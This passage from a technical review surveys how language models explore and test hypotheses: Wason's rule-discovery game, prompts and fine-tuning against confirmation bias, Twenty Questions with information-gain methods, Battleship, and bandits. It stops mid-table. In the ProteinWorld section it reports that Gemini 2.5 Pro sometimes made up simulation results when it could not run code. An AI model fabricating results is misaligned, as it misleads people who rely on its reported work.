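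Another student also began with even numbers that go up by two, but her third triple was 2-6-10. It fitted the rule, so the numbers didn't have to go up by two. Then 6-4-2 did not fit, so the order mattered. Later 1-17-23 fitted, so the numbers didn't have to be even. She announced the correct rule after nine triples and nine minutes.

The difference can be expressed in bits. Suppose four rules are equally likely: even numbers rising by two, any numbers rising by two, rising even numbers, and any rising numbers. The triple 8-10-12 fits all four, so testing it yields 0 bits. Testing 2-6-10, which fits only the last two, yields 1 bit. If the answer is yes, testing 1-17-23 separates the remaining two rules and yields another bit.

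If the student's rule is too narrow, only a "yes" to a triple that breaks it can refute it. If she thinks the rule is "numbers rising by two" and tries 6-4-2, she expects a "no" and gets one, so the answer doesn't refute her rule.

Six of Wason's 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. The average ratio of triples incompatible with a student's stated reasons to compatible ones was 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The remaining student never announced a rule. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average against 3.7 for the 22. After students were told that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

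### When a positive test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that testing positive cases, those expected to fit the hypothesis, is often sensible. These results therefore don't show that people should generally look for cases that break their hypothesis. A doctor who thinks that certain risk factors cause a disease can look for healthy people who have all of them, which is a positive test that can refute the hypothesis.

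Let t be the share of all cases that have the property of interest, and h the share that the hypothesis predicts will have it. Let z⁺ be the probability that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the probability that a negative test does. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ · (1 − h)/h

If the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule, h ≈ t and the formula reduces to z⁺ ≈ z⁻ · (1 − t)/t. For a disease that affects 1% of people, checking someone the hypothesis identifies as a patient (a positive test) is then about 99 times as likely to refute it as checking someone it rules out (a negative test), because few of the people it rules out have the disease.

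Wason's game differs because he designed it so that the obvious hypotheses lie entirely inside the true rule. Every positive test then gets a "yes", so z⁺ is zero and only negative tests can disprove the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish between testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will not fit the rule and testing cases that are most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The two are the same in Wason's game but can conflict elsewhere.

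### The game for language models

Jhaveri and colleagues put their hidden rules in groups of four, such as "all prime", "non-increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and chose starting triples that fit all four. The model therefore can't tell from a starting triple such as 97-67-37 which of the four is the hidden rule. The test set had 16 rules with five starting triples each, for a total of 80 episodes.

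In each of 45 turns, the model guesses the rule and then proposes a triple. The program reports whether the triple fits the actual rule but gives no feedback on the guess. An episode counts as solved if any guess is right, even if the model later abandons it. This is more lenient than Wason's procedure because the model never has to decide that it has enough evidence.

To measure confirmation bias, a second language model translates each guess into a Python function, and the program runs the function on the next triple. The triple is compatible if it fits the guess and incompatible if it doesn't. The ratio is

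I:C = total incompatible tests / total compatible tests

counted up to the first correct guess, or over the whole episode if there is none. A ratio of 0.14 means about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones. The values are not strictly comparable with Wason's, because he checked each stated reason against all the later triples too, and averaged the students' ratios.

Klayman and Ha's objection applies to this measure. Suppose the model guesses "all prime" and the hidden rule is "all positive". The triple 4-6-8 is incompatible with the guess, gets a "yes" and refutes it. If the guess and the hidden rule are swapped, the same triple is compatible with the guess, gets a "no" and again refutes it. Both are good tests, but only the first raises the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad. However,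 several are quite narrow, including "all prime", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". The ratio is therefore best read as a description of a model's testing habits, with the success rate as the evidence that those habits helped.

The team tested eight models, three of them both with and without thinking mode, which makes eleven configurations. Without special instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1, so all the models favoured compatible tests. GPT-4o solved nine of 80 episodes, all with its first guess, before running any tests.

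Configurations with higher ratios tended to succeed more often among the thinking configurations and, more weakly, among the others. But switching on thinking mode raised success while lowering the ratio. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 0.33 to 0.41 as the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same directions. Thinking mode must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same evidence.

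### Two instructions from psychology

The Think-in-Opposites instruction comes from Branchini, Burro and Bianchi's *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023). The version for language models is a request for a triple with one feature reversed, along with guidance on interpreting the result. The feature is probably irrelevant if the new triple still fits the rule, and may be crucial if it doesn't.

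There is good evidence that thinking in opposites helps people with this task. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports a later experiment with 180 participants. One group was taught to list features of the starting triple and test their opposites, a second only listed features and tested triples that had them, and a third had no training. Their success rates were 78%, 38% and 37% respectively, so the improvement came from using opposites rather than from attending to the features. The group taught to use opposites was more likely to try a descending triple, which is the informative opposite when the rule is "increasing", so the benefit might be smaller for other rules.

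The Dual-Goal instruction presents the task as a search for two rules. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX, all others MED, and the model must state a rule for each. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". According to Klayman and Ha, this wording helped people, even though they made even fewer negative tests than usual, because they treated DAX and MED as separate hypotheses and looked for positive examples of both. A triple chosen as an example of MED is also a counterexample to the DAX rule.

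In human studies summarised by Branchini and colleagues, the benefit depended on which MED example participants saw. About 75% succeeded with 6-4-2, but only about 20% with 4-4-4. The prompt for language models gives no MED example, so it lacks what may be the most useful part.

The table shows the share of episodes solved, with the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests in brackets.

| Model | No extra instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
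|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 (0.15) | 0.36 (0.35) | 0.40 (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.48 (0.26) | 0.58 (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.41 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.54) | 0.60 (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.35 (0.32) | 0.46 (0.48) | 0.50 (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 (0.36) | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.58 (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 (0.66) | 0.78 (0.75) | 0.78 (0.77) |
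| **Without thinking mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 (0.35) | 0.06 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 (0.72) | 0.29 (0.90) | 0.13 (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.33 (0.50) | 0.36 (0.63) | 0.10 (0.46) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.21 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 (0.25) | 0.16 (0.17) | 0.14 (0.34) |

Jhaveri and colleagues' headline result is that average success rose from 42% to 56%. This covers only the six configurations that used thinking mode, and 56% is the average for the two instructions, which reached 55% and 57%. Without thinking mode, average success rose from 19% to 25% under Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% under Dual-Goal.

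Qwen3-32B's thinking mode improved because it solved more episodes after testing, not because its first guesses were better. Without the instruction, its first guess was right in 12 episodes and it solved another 21 after testing. With Think-in-Opposites, the numbers were 10 and 39. QwQ-32B also improved under Think-in-Opposites, from 0.50 to 0.59, although its ratio hardly changed, so the instruction may also help models choose better tests of the same kind or think of better rules.

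The poor results without thinking mode may arise because the prompt requires the model to reply with only the triple or the rule, which leaves it nowhere to work out an opposite. Dual-Goal also made Qwen3-32B's first guess less accurate. That guess was right in 18 episodes normally but in only 8 when the model had to state two rules, and the model solved no more episodes after that. A version that lets these models write out some reasoning would be worth trying.

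The two instructions also helped with different rules. For the thinking configurations, Dual-Goal raised average success on the three rules about signs ("all positive", "all negative" and "mixed signs") from 14% to 72%, which accounts for most of its net gain. On rules about number properties, such as primes and cubes, it lowered success from 65% to 57%. The gains from Think-in-Opposites were spread more evenly across the rules. The 80 episodes contain only 16 hidden rules, so a different selection of rules could considerably change the size of the Dual-Goal effect.

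### Training on the prompted tests

Jhaveri and colleagues distilled Think-in-Opposites because Dual-Goal changes the format of the answers. A "teacher" model played 1,600 training episodes of 45 tests each with the instruction. The "student" learned to reproduce those 72,000 tests and the reasoning behind them without the instruction. The examples included episodes that the teacher never solved but left out the guessing turns, so the training targeted the choice of tests.

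In some runs, the student learned from its own prompted tests. In others, the 8B model learned from the 32B model, with or without the instruction. All results below are for thinking mode. The last column shows success in the blicket game, which none of the models trained on.

| Model | Trained on | Instruction at use | Number rules | Blickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | No | 0.21 | 0.32 |
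| Qwen3-8B | – | Yes | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its own prompted tests | No | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | The 32B model's ordinary tests | No | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | The 32B model's prompted tests | No | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | No | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | Yes | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own prompted tests | No | 0.64 | 0.77 |

On number rules, both models that learned from themselves performed about as well as the prompted teacher. The improvement was clear for the 32B model (p = 0.0003) but borderline for the 8B model (p = 0.053). The trained 32B model still behaved somewhat differently from its teacher. Its ratio rose only to 0.33, compared with 0.54 under the instruction, and it averaged 9.6 tests in the episodes it solved, compared with 6.4 for the prompted model.

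Training also helped the 8B model more than the instruction did. The model reached 0.59 after learning from the prompted 32B model, compared with 0.36 when it was only given the instruction. Part of this gain came from having a larger teacher, since training on the 32B model's ordinary tests raised the student to 0.44. For someone who must run a small model, this is the study's strongest argument for fine-tuning.

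It is less clear what the students learned. The test rules did not appear in training, but many closely resembled rules that did, in pairs such as "all even" and "all odd", "ascending" and "descending", and "all end with 6" and "all end with 1". The students may have learned from the teacher's reasoning which kinds of rule to expect, as well as to try opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues did not train a model on its own ordinary tests, which would have shown how much practice at the game contributes by itself.

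### Transfer to blickets and mathematics

The blicket game better tests whether the habit is general, because it uses objects and a machine instead of numbers. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 192 episodes with four or eight objects and added an XOR rule, under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine, to the usual AND and OR rules. To solve an episode, the model had to name both the blickets and the rule.

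The 32B model trained on number rules improved from 0.57 to 0.77, a statistically clear gain. It had seen no blickets in training, so it must have learned something more general than a list of likely number rules. Without that training, the model scored 0.86 when given the instruction reworded for the blicket game. With both, it scored 0.85, so the training added nothing once the model had the instruction.

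None of the 8B models improved significantly on the blicket task. Even the model that had nearly tripled its success on number rules rose only from 0.32 to 0.38 (p = 0.15). The evidence for transfer to blickets therefore comes from a single model. The effect of the instruction also varied. It raised success by an average of 9 percentage points across the thinking configurations, but by only 2 for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Without thinking mode, it did not raise success on average.

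The team also tried mathematics, where a model that has made a mistake may repeat the same line of reasoning. They gave the self-trained models problems from AIME 2025, an American competition for school students, and from a harder set, Beyond AIME. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The 8B model's final success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.60 on AIME 2025 (from 10 to 18 of the 30 problems, p = 0.039) and from 0.30 to 0.40 on Beyond AIME (p = 0.041). The 32B model's rate rose from 0.73 to 0.80 on AIME 2025 and from 0.52 to 0.54 on Beyond AIME, but neither increase was significant.

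This pattern is curious because the 8B model showed no significant transfer to blickets, a task much more like the number game. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had less room to improve in mathematics. The significance tests also used only the final outcome, so they don't separate better self-correction from a better first attempt. Nobody told the untrained model to try a different approach after each mistake, so the mathematics results don't show whether training works better than prompting.

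Narrow training can damage other abilities, so the team ran all the trained models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The self-trained 8B model dropped from 91.9% to 89.9%, while the 32B model stayed level at about 93%. The 8B models that had learned from the 32B model improved slightly. These results are reassuring, but GSM8K tests only one kind of ability.

### Judges, guesses and a famous task

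Llama 3.3 70B decided whether each guess matched the hidden rule, using notes on which wordings to accept. One of the researchers checked 200 of its decisions on number rules and agreed with 198. Agreement on the compatibility of tests was 197 of 200, and the figures for blickets were similar.

These are good results, but an episode counts as solved if the judge accepts one of 45 guesses. If the judge wrongly accepted one wrong guess in a thousand, it would count as solved 4.4% of the episodes in which every guess was wrong. Such errors would affect all the conditions, but they could favour an instruction that makes a model's guesses more varied. Checking the first accepted guess in each solved episode would settle whether such errors affected the results.

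The ratio also assumes that the announced guess is the model's actual hypothesis. To check this, the researchers took 100 guesses from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and resampled each turn ten times. The new guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time, so the ratio is a somewhat noisy measure of how a model tests its beliefs.

Wason's task is probably in the models' training data. The new rules and starting triples make it impossible to answer from memory, but the prompt keeps some of Wason's wording nearly unchanged, including the remark that the rule is not something like "all numbers above 50". A model could therefore recognise the experiment and recall its lesson, which would make its scores higher than in an unfamiliar investigation. This would not easily explain the difference between two prompts, unless the instruction itself prompts that recall.

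Jhaveri and colleagues did test a related worry, that models succeed when the hidden rule is one they would guess anyway. They gave three Qwen3 models in thinking mode a list of 12 candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests and five guesses. A higher ratio still correlated with higher success (ρ = 0.34, p = 0.021), but Think-in-Opposites now made little difference to success. It raised the ratio by about two-thirds in the 8B model and more than doubled it in the other two. Success rose from 69% to 78% for the 8B model, stayed at 79% for the 14B model and rose from 77% to 79% for the 32B model.

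The researchers attribute this to the easier task, where good exploration could make less difference. That may be part of the reason, but about a fifth of the episodes still failed. Twelve equally likely rules have 3.58 bits of uncertainty, and four yes-or-no tests can yield up to 4 bits, so well-chosen tests might have identified nearly every rule. Alternatively, the instruction may help mainly by making models think of rules they would otherwise miss, an advantage that a ready-made list removes. If so, the instruction would serve partly the same purpose as the hypothesis sampling that GX-Chen and colleagues proposed for blickets.

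### Word categories and newer models

The strongest model in these experiments was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, tested 12 models, some newer, on a word version of the game, partly because the 2-4-6 task probably appears in models' training data. The player might see the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier (a small primate) and have to discover that the category is "animal". The starting words always come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates, so most first hypotheses are too narrow and negative tests are needed, as in Wason's original. A model had up to 20 turns in each of 100 games and was told whether its guesses were right.

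GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the games, GPT-OSS-120B 68%, and the best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, 41%. Models that made more positive tests tended to do worse (ρ = −0.78), and only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive. So at least in this game, not all newer models share the preference for confirming tests that Jhaveri and colleagues found in every model they studied.

To address Klayman and Ha's objection more directly, Bertolazzi and colleagues also used GPT-5-Mini to label every hypothesis as narrower than the true category, broader, overlapping, separate or identical, so they could tell whether each test had refuted the hypothesis. Models that ran fewer positive tests refuted their hypotheses more often (ρ = −0.94). This supports using negative tests as a sign of good exploration in games built like Wason's, but not in investigations where the first hypothesis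 is likely to be too broad.

Good testing did not always lead to the right rule. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest share of positive tests and the highest rate of refutation, but not the highest success rate. In 23 of the 25 games that GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it guessed at some point a rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Counterexamples can eliminate such a guess, but the model still has to think of a better one. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried neither instruction nor any fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much they would help a model that already looks for counterexamples.

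## Twenty Questions: calculating the best question against training the model to ask it

Think-in-Opposites steers a model towards informative tests without measuring how informative each one is. A program can estimate this directly in Twenty Questions, where one player thinks of something, such as an animal, and the other has 20 yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. Choudhury and colleagues' procedure, BED-LLM (BED stands for Bayesian experimental design), estimates the expected information gain (EIG) of several possible questions before every turn. Hartmann and colleagues instead use EIG as a training reward in their method, ASIG (amortised sequential information gathering). Their July 2026 paper also compares the two methods directly.

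### How BED-LLM chooses a question

A separate language model, the answerer, knows the target and answers each question without seeing the rest of the game. The questioner knows only the category, such as "animal". BED-LLM repeats five steps.

1. The program prompts the model for a varied list of candidates that fit all the answers so far, aiming for at least 15.
2. The program checks each candidate against the history by having the model answer every earlier question as if that candidate were the target. If the model gives an observed answer a probability below 0.2, the program removes the candidate. The survivors count as equally likely.
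3. The model sees the list and proposes 15 questions that would divide it roughly evenly.
4. The program estimates the EIG of each question.
5. The program asks the best question and adds the answer to the history. If only one candidate remains, it asks whether that is the target.

Step 2 is necessary because models list candidates that contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's 15 names included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The same model rejected both when asked about each one separately. The equal weights correct for models' tendency to produce some names much more often than others. When asked 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, a model mostly named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh.

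For step 4, let pₙ be the probability that the model answers "yes" if candidate n is the target, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over the N candidates. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

and the earlier EIG formula for noisy answers becomes

EIG ≈ h(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ h(pₙ)

The model only has to assign probabilities to "yes" and "no", which is easier than assigning reliable probabilities to every animal it can name.

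### An example with eight animals

Suppose the list contains an owl, a parrot, a penguin, an eagle, a shark, a frog, a bear and a bee. "Is it a bird?" splits them four and four, so the first term is 1 bit. The answer is certain for each animal, so the second term is 0 and the information gain is 1 bit. "Is it an owl?" has a one in eight chance of a "yes", so its information gain is h(1/8), or about 0.54 bits.

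Suppose the model is less sure how the answerer would interpret a question such as "Is it noisy?", and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for four animals and 0.1 for the other four. The first term is again 1 bit, but the second is 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The question divides the list evenly, but its vagueness makes it worth slightly less than a guess at one animal.

With only eight animals, good questions save little time. Three questions that each halve the candidates identify the animal and a fourth turn names it, while guessing one animal after another takes 4.5 turns on average. With 1,024 animals, halving takes 11 turns and guessing takes an average of 512.5.

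### Gains over plain prompting

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. They report that BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for its next question. Across the 18 combinations of model and category in their main results, the average gain was slightly larger, from 30% to 71%. Gains ranged from 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B on miscellaneous things to 72 points for Mistral Large on celebrities.

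The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the procedure. The table gives the average success over the same 18 combinations and the time Qwen2.5-72B needed for all 100 animals.

| Method | Average success | Time for 100 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30% | 26 minutes |
| Plain prompt with reasoning before each question | 40% | 35 minutes |
| BED-LLM without the filter in step 2 | 27% | 3 hours 11 minutes |
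| BED-LLM, but the model judges which question is best | 39% | 45 minutes |
| BED-LLM with only the first term of the estimate | 58% | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| BED-LLM | 71% | 2 hours 29 minutes |

Without the filter, the extra computation produced slightly worse results than a plain prompt. Most of the gain disappeared when the model saw the same candidate questions but had to judge for itself which was most informative, instead of relying on the calculation. Much of BED-LLM's success with these models therefore came from work that the program did for them.

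The advantage was smaller when Choudhury and colleagues had models recommend films after five multiple-choice questions about a person's taste. Taste is harder to express as a list of distinct candidates, and a plain prompt already did fairly well.

### Training on the same quantity

For ASIG, Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have 7 and 14 billion weights, on 1,000 targets in 20 categories such as musical instruments, cities and fruit. From a given point in a game, the model produces eight continuations of up to three turns, and each one receives its own reward.

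The reward adds the EIG of the first question, estimated in the same way as in BED-LLM, to a score for winning:

R = EIG + (r₁ + 0.9 · r₂ + 0.81 · r₃) / 2.71

Each r is 5 if that turn names the target and −1 if it doesn't. Three turns without a correct guess contribute −1 in total, and a correct guess on the third turn raises this to 0.79. That guess adds 1.79 points, while a perfect question scores only 1 point more than a useless one.

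The untrained models rarely guessed a specific target, so the researchers used a curriculum in which the reward counted only winning for the first 20 of 40 passes and then also included the EIG term.

A game with a honey bee as the target shows the intended improvement. The untrained 14B model learned early that the animal was a herbivore that lived in groups. It then went through deer, pigs, elephants and other mammals until it ran out of questions, without ever asking whether the animal was a mammal. The trained model asked that first, established that the animal had wings and was an insect, and named the honey bee on turn 11.

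### The direct comparison

Hartmann and colleagues tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories they had left out of training. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
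| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

Training more than doubled the 7B model's success in both categories, but added only 4.2 and 1.8 points for the 14B model. ASIG beat BED-LLM in two of the four settings. Its lead with the 7B model on animals is too small to mean much, since the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points for ASIG and 4.0 for BED-LLM. Their averages over the four settings are almost equal, at 22.6% for ASIG and 22.4% for BED-LLM.

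The trained model took as long per game as the untrained one, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. Choudhury and colleagues' own timings imply a ratio of about six, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the implementation. These ratios leave out training time, which a developer would have to recover over many games.

With the 14B model on animals, BED-LLM scored nearly nine points below the untrained model, which is surprising because Choudhury and colleagues never saw it reduce success. Both papers used the same 100 animals, but Choudhury and colleagues scored the questioner's best candidate after the last answer, while Hartmann and colleagues required the questioner to name the target within its 20 turns. Hartmann and colleagues also used a reimplementation of BED-LLM and smaller models than most of those in the original tests. Any of these differences could have put BED-LLM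 at a disadvantage.

The stricter scoring also makes ASIG's gains harder to interpret. After training, the 7B model made specific guesses earlier and more often. A model that seldom names an animal can win more games by guessing more, even if its other questions are no better. Hartmann and colleagues did not train a model on the winning score alone, so it is unclear how much the EIG term contributed. They list separating the two parts of the reward as future work.

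This workshop paper tested only two small models on two categories, so its conclusions are narrow. It shows that, in this implementation, fine-tuning can give a small model roughly the same success as a compute-heavy calculation before every question. The results give little reason to expect the same from larger models, since training already helped much less at 14B. The paper didn't test BED-LLM on a trained model, which might do better than either method alone.

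### Transfer to medical questions

Hartmann and colleagues tested transfer on MediQ, a simulated consultation in which the model plays a doctor. The doctor can question a patient, played by another model, before answering a multiple-choice question about the case. The models had no medical fine-tuning.

The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% before training to 47.6% after. When it chose to answer rather than continue asking, its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.8%, and its rate of overconfidence (committing to a wrong answer) fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, while its overconfidence rose from 20.7% to 22.2%.

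These changes are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so they are at best weak evidence that practice at Twenty Questions makes a model better at medical questioning. The results on three general benchmarks are more reassuring, since training changed each score by at most 0.2 points. Hartmann and colleagues did not run BED-LLM on MediQ, so their results don't show which method adapts better to medicine.

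### Rewarding a change in belief

A related method, ΔBelief-RL, does not use the list of candidates. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward the model for a question when the answer raises the probability that the model gives to the true target. The reward grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and is zero if the probability falls.

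In the eight-animal example, an even split doubles the true animal's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of 1 bit. A guess at one animal gains 3 bits if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, an average of 0.54. For both questions, the average gain equals the EIG, as it always does when the model updates its beliefs correctly and the answers are certain. ΔBelief-RL then rewards the same thing as EIG on average, but the reward in each game depends more on luck. Hartmann and colleagues object that a change in one probability may not reflect a genuine gain in information. That concern is reasonable when the model updates badly, though an EIG estimate can also be misleading if the list omits the true target.

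Auzina and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, without thinking mode, and tested them on 433 new targets. They started from models they had already fine-tuned on example questions from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

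Rewarding progress during the game evidently helped more than rewarding only the result. However, ΔBelief-RL also credited each turn separately, while the outcome-only method gave every turn in a game the same credit, so the belief reward may not explain all of the difference. Both trained models beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 14.4% with no training on the game. Auzina and colleagues also report improvements on customer service and personalisation tasks, which is somewhat broader evidence of transfer than there is for ASIG. They did not compare their models with BED-LLM.

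### Battleship: better questions and better use of the answers

Twenty Questions doesn't show how much a good question helps a player that uses the answer badly. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game called Collaborative Battleship. A "Captain" searches for four hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board, with up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots. A "Spotter" sees the whole board and answers the questions. GPT-5 played the Spotter whenever a model played the Captain.

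The program around the Captain keeps a large sample of boards that could still be the real one. A language model proposes up to ten questions and translates them into Python functions, which the program runs on every sampled board. If a share p of the boards, by weight, gives the answer "yes", and the Spotter is wrong with probability ε, then

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε) · p) − h(ε)

Grand and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so any question can yield at most 0.53 bits of information. After each answer, the program lowers the weight of boards inconsistent with the answer but keeps them, since the answer might be wrong.

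The program can also choose the shot most likely to hit and decide whether to shoot now or ask another question first. The researchers added these abilities in stages. The table gives the targeting score (F1), which combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship tiles found.

| Captain | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
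| Program chooses the questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Program chooses the shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Program chooses both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Program also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | Not tested |

When the program chose the questions for Llama 4 Scout, their average EIG nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but the model's score hardly improved because it still aimed badly. Most of the gain came when the program chose the shots. A program that asked no questions and always took the most promising shot scored 0.614, far above either weaker model alone and about equal to the average of 0.615 for the 42 human participants.

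The questions helped only when something reliable used the answers. With the program choosing the shots, Llama 4 Scout's own questions raised the score from 0.614 to 0.685, and better questions raised it to 0.741. A study that measures only information gain could miss that the questions' value depends on how the answers are used.

With all three forms of help, Llama 4 Scout beat GPT-5 alone in 67% of comparisons on the same boards, at about 1% of the cost. GPT-4o had the same win rate at about 35% of the cost. These savings depend on a program that can generate valid Battleship boards, and Grand and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to write or learn such a program for less artificial problems. They also repeated the experiment with the board game Guess Who?, where help with questions and moves raised the success rate from 30% to 72% for Llama 4 Scout and from 62% to 90% for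 GPT-4o.

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the program in Battleship. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective versions of these strategies internally.

### Newer models that do the calculation themselves

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tested that possibility more directly with other models. It examined whether models can update probabilities correctly in their own text, using Twenty Questions and an invented laboratory called ProteinWorld. In ProteinWorld, the model receives the prior probabilities of eight fictional proteins and the exact distributions for six experiments. It chooses experiments and, after each result, states a new posterior, which the researchers compare with the correct one.

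Without a chain of reasoning, all five open models ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal agent did, in both environments. Reasoning greatly reduced the errors of the three newer models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. In one example, the correct probability of a protein was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with reasoning.

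A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior, so a good estimate requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up simulation results. In one case, it gave a protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. With Python available, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27%. For this kind of problem, the model needed a way to run code but didn't need a program to manage its beliefs.

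Filbry and colleagues then compared BED-LLM with a single prompt on the three newer open models. The prompt told the model to list up to ten animals that were still possible, propose up to ten questions, calculate the EIG of each and ask the best one. If three or fewer animals remained, the model had to guess the most likely one. With reasoning switched on, this prompt matched BED-LLM throughout the game and sometimes exceeded it.

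The blicket experiments lacked a control much like this one, in which a model keeps and prunes its own list of hypotheses without code to check it. The result suggests that the external program in BED-LLM mainly made up for weaknesses in older models. The strategy itself remained useful, since the prompt spelled out nearly all of it. Filbry and colleagues did not also test a plainer prompt, so it is unclear whether the newer models would have followed the strategy without being told to.

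The evidence is still limited because the comparison covered 40 animals and measured success but not compute. Reasoning can use a lot of compute, and in ProteinWorld the models often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens. The study is also not fully independent of the ASIG comparison, because the two papers share an author and Hartmann and colleagues drew on Filbry's implementation of BED-LLM.

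The most useful next experiment for choosing between prompting and training would be to give this prompt to a small model in thinking mode and compare it with the same model after training on EIG. Hartmann and colleagues plan to extend ASIG to reasoning models. Their results show that training can replace a compute-intensive program for models that answer immediately, but a model that can reason through the calculation may need neither the program nor the training.

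## Choosing between uncertain rewards: summaries, algorithms and training

In Twenty Questions, every question uses one turn, so a player can concentrate on what it will reveal. Some investigations must also produce good results along the way. A doctor who tries a new treatment learns something about it, but the patient might have done better on the usual one. The *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is the simplest version of this problem. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and sees only the payout of the option chosen. Trying a little-known option (exploration) may mean a lower payout now but lead to higher ones later. Choosing the option with the best record (exploitation) is safer in the short run, but the player may never find a better one.

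Good strategies for choosing between uncertain rewards have long been known and take a few lines of code. Researchers can therefore test how much help a language model needs by giving it more or less of the algorithm, as a summary, as numbers in the prompt or as training data.

### Regret and the upper-confidence-bound rule

*Regret* is the expected payout a player loses by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option pays μ* on average and the option chosen in round t pays μ(aₜ), the regret after T rounds is

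R = T · μ* − Σ μ(aₜ)

A player who settles on a worse option loses the same amount in every later round, so regret grows in proportion to T. With a good strategy, regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) is one such strategy. It chooses the option with the highest value of

average payout so far + α · √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the player has tried that option, and α sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player tries an option and slowly grows while the player neglects it. An untried option has an unlimited bonus, so UCB tries everything once before it repeats anything.

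Suppose a player has made 100 choices among three options that pay either 1 or 0.

| Option | Payouts | Average | Value with α = 0.5 | Value with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
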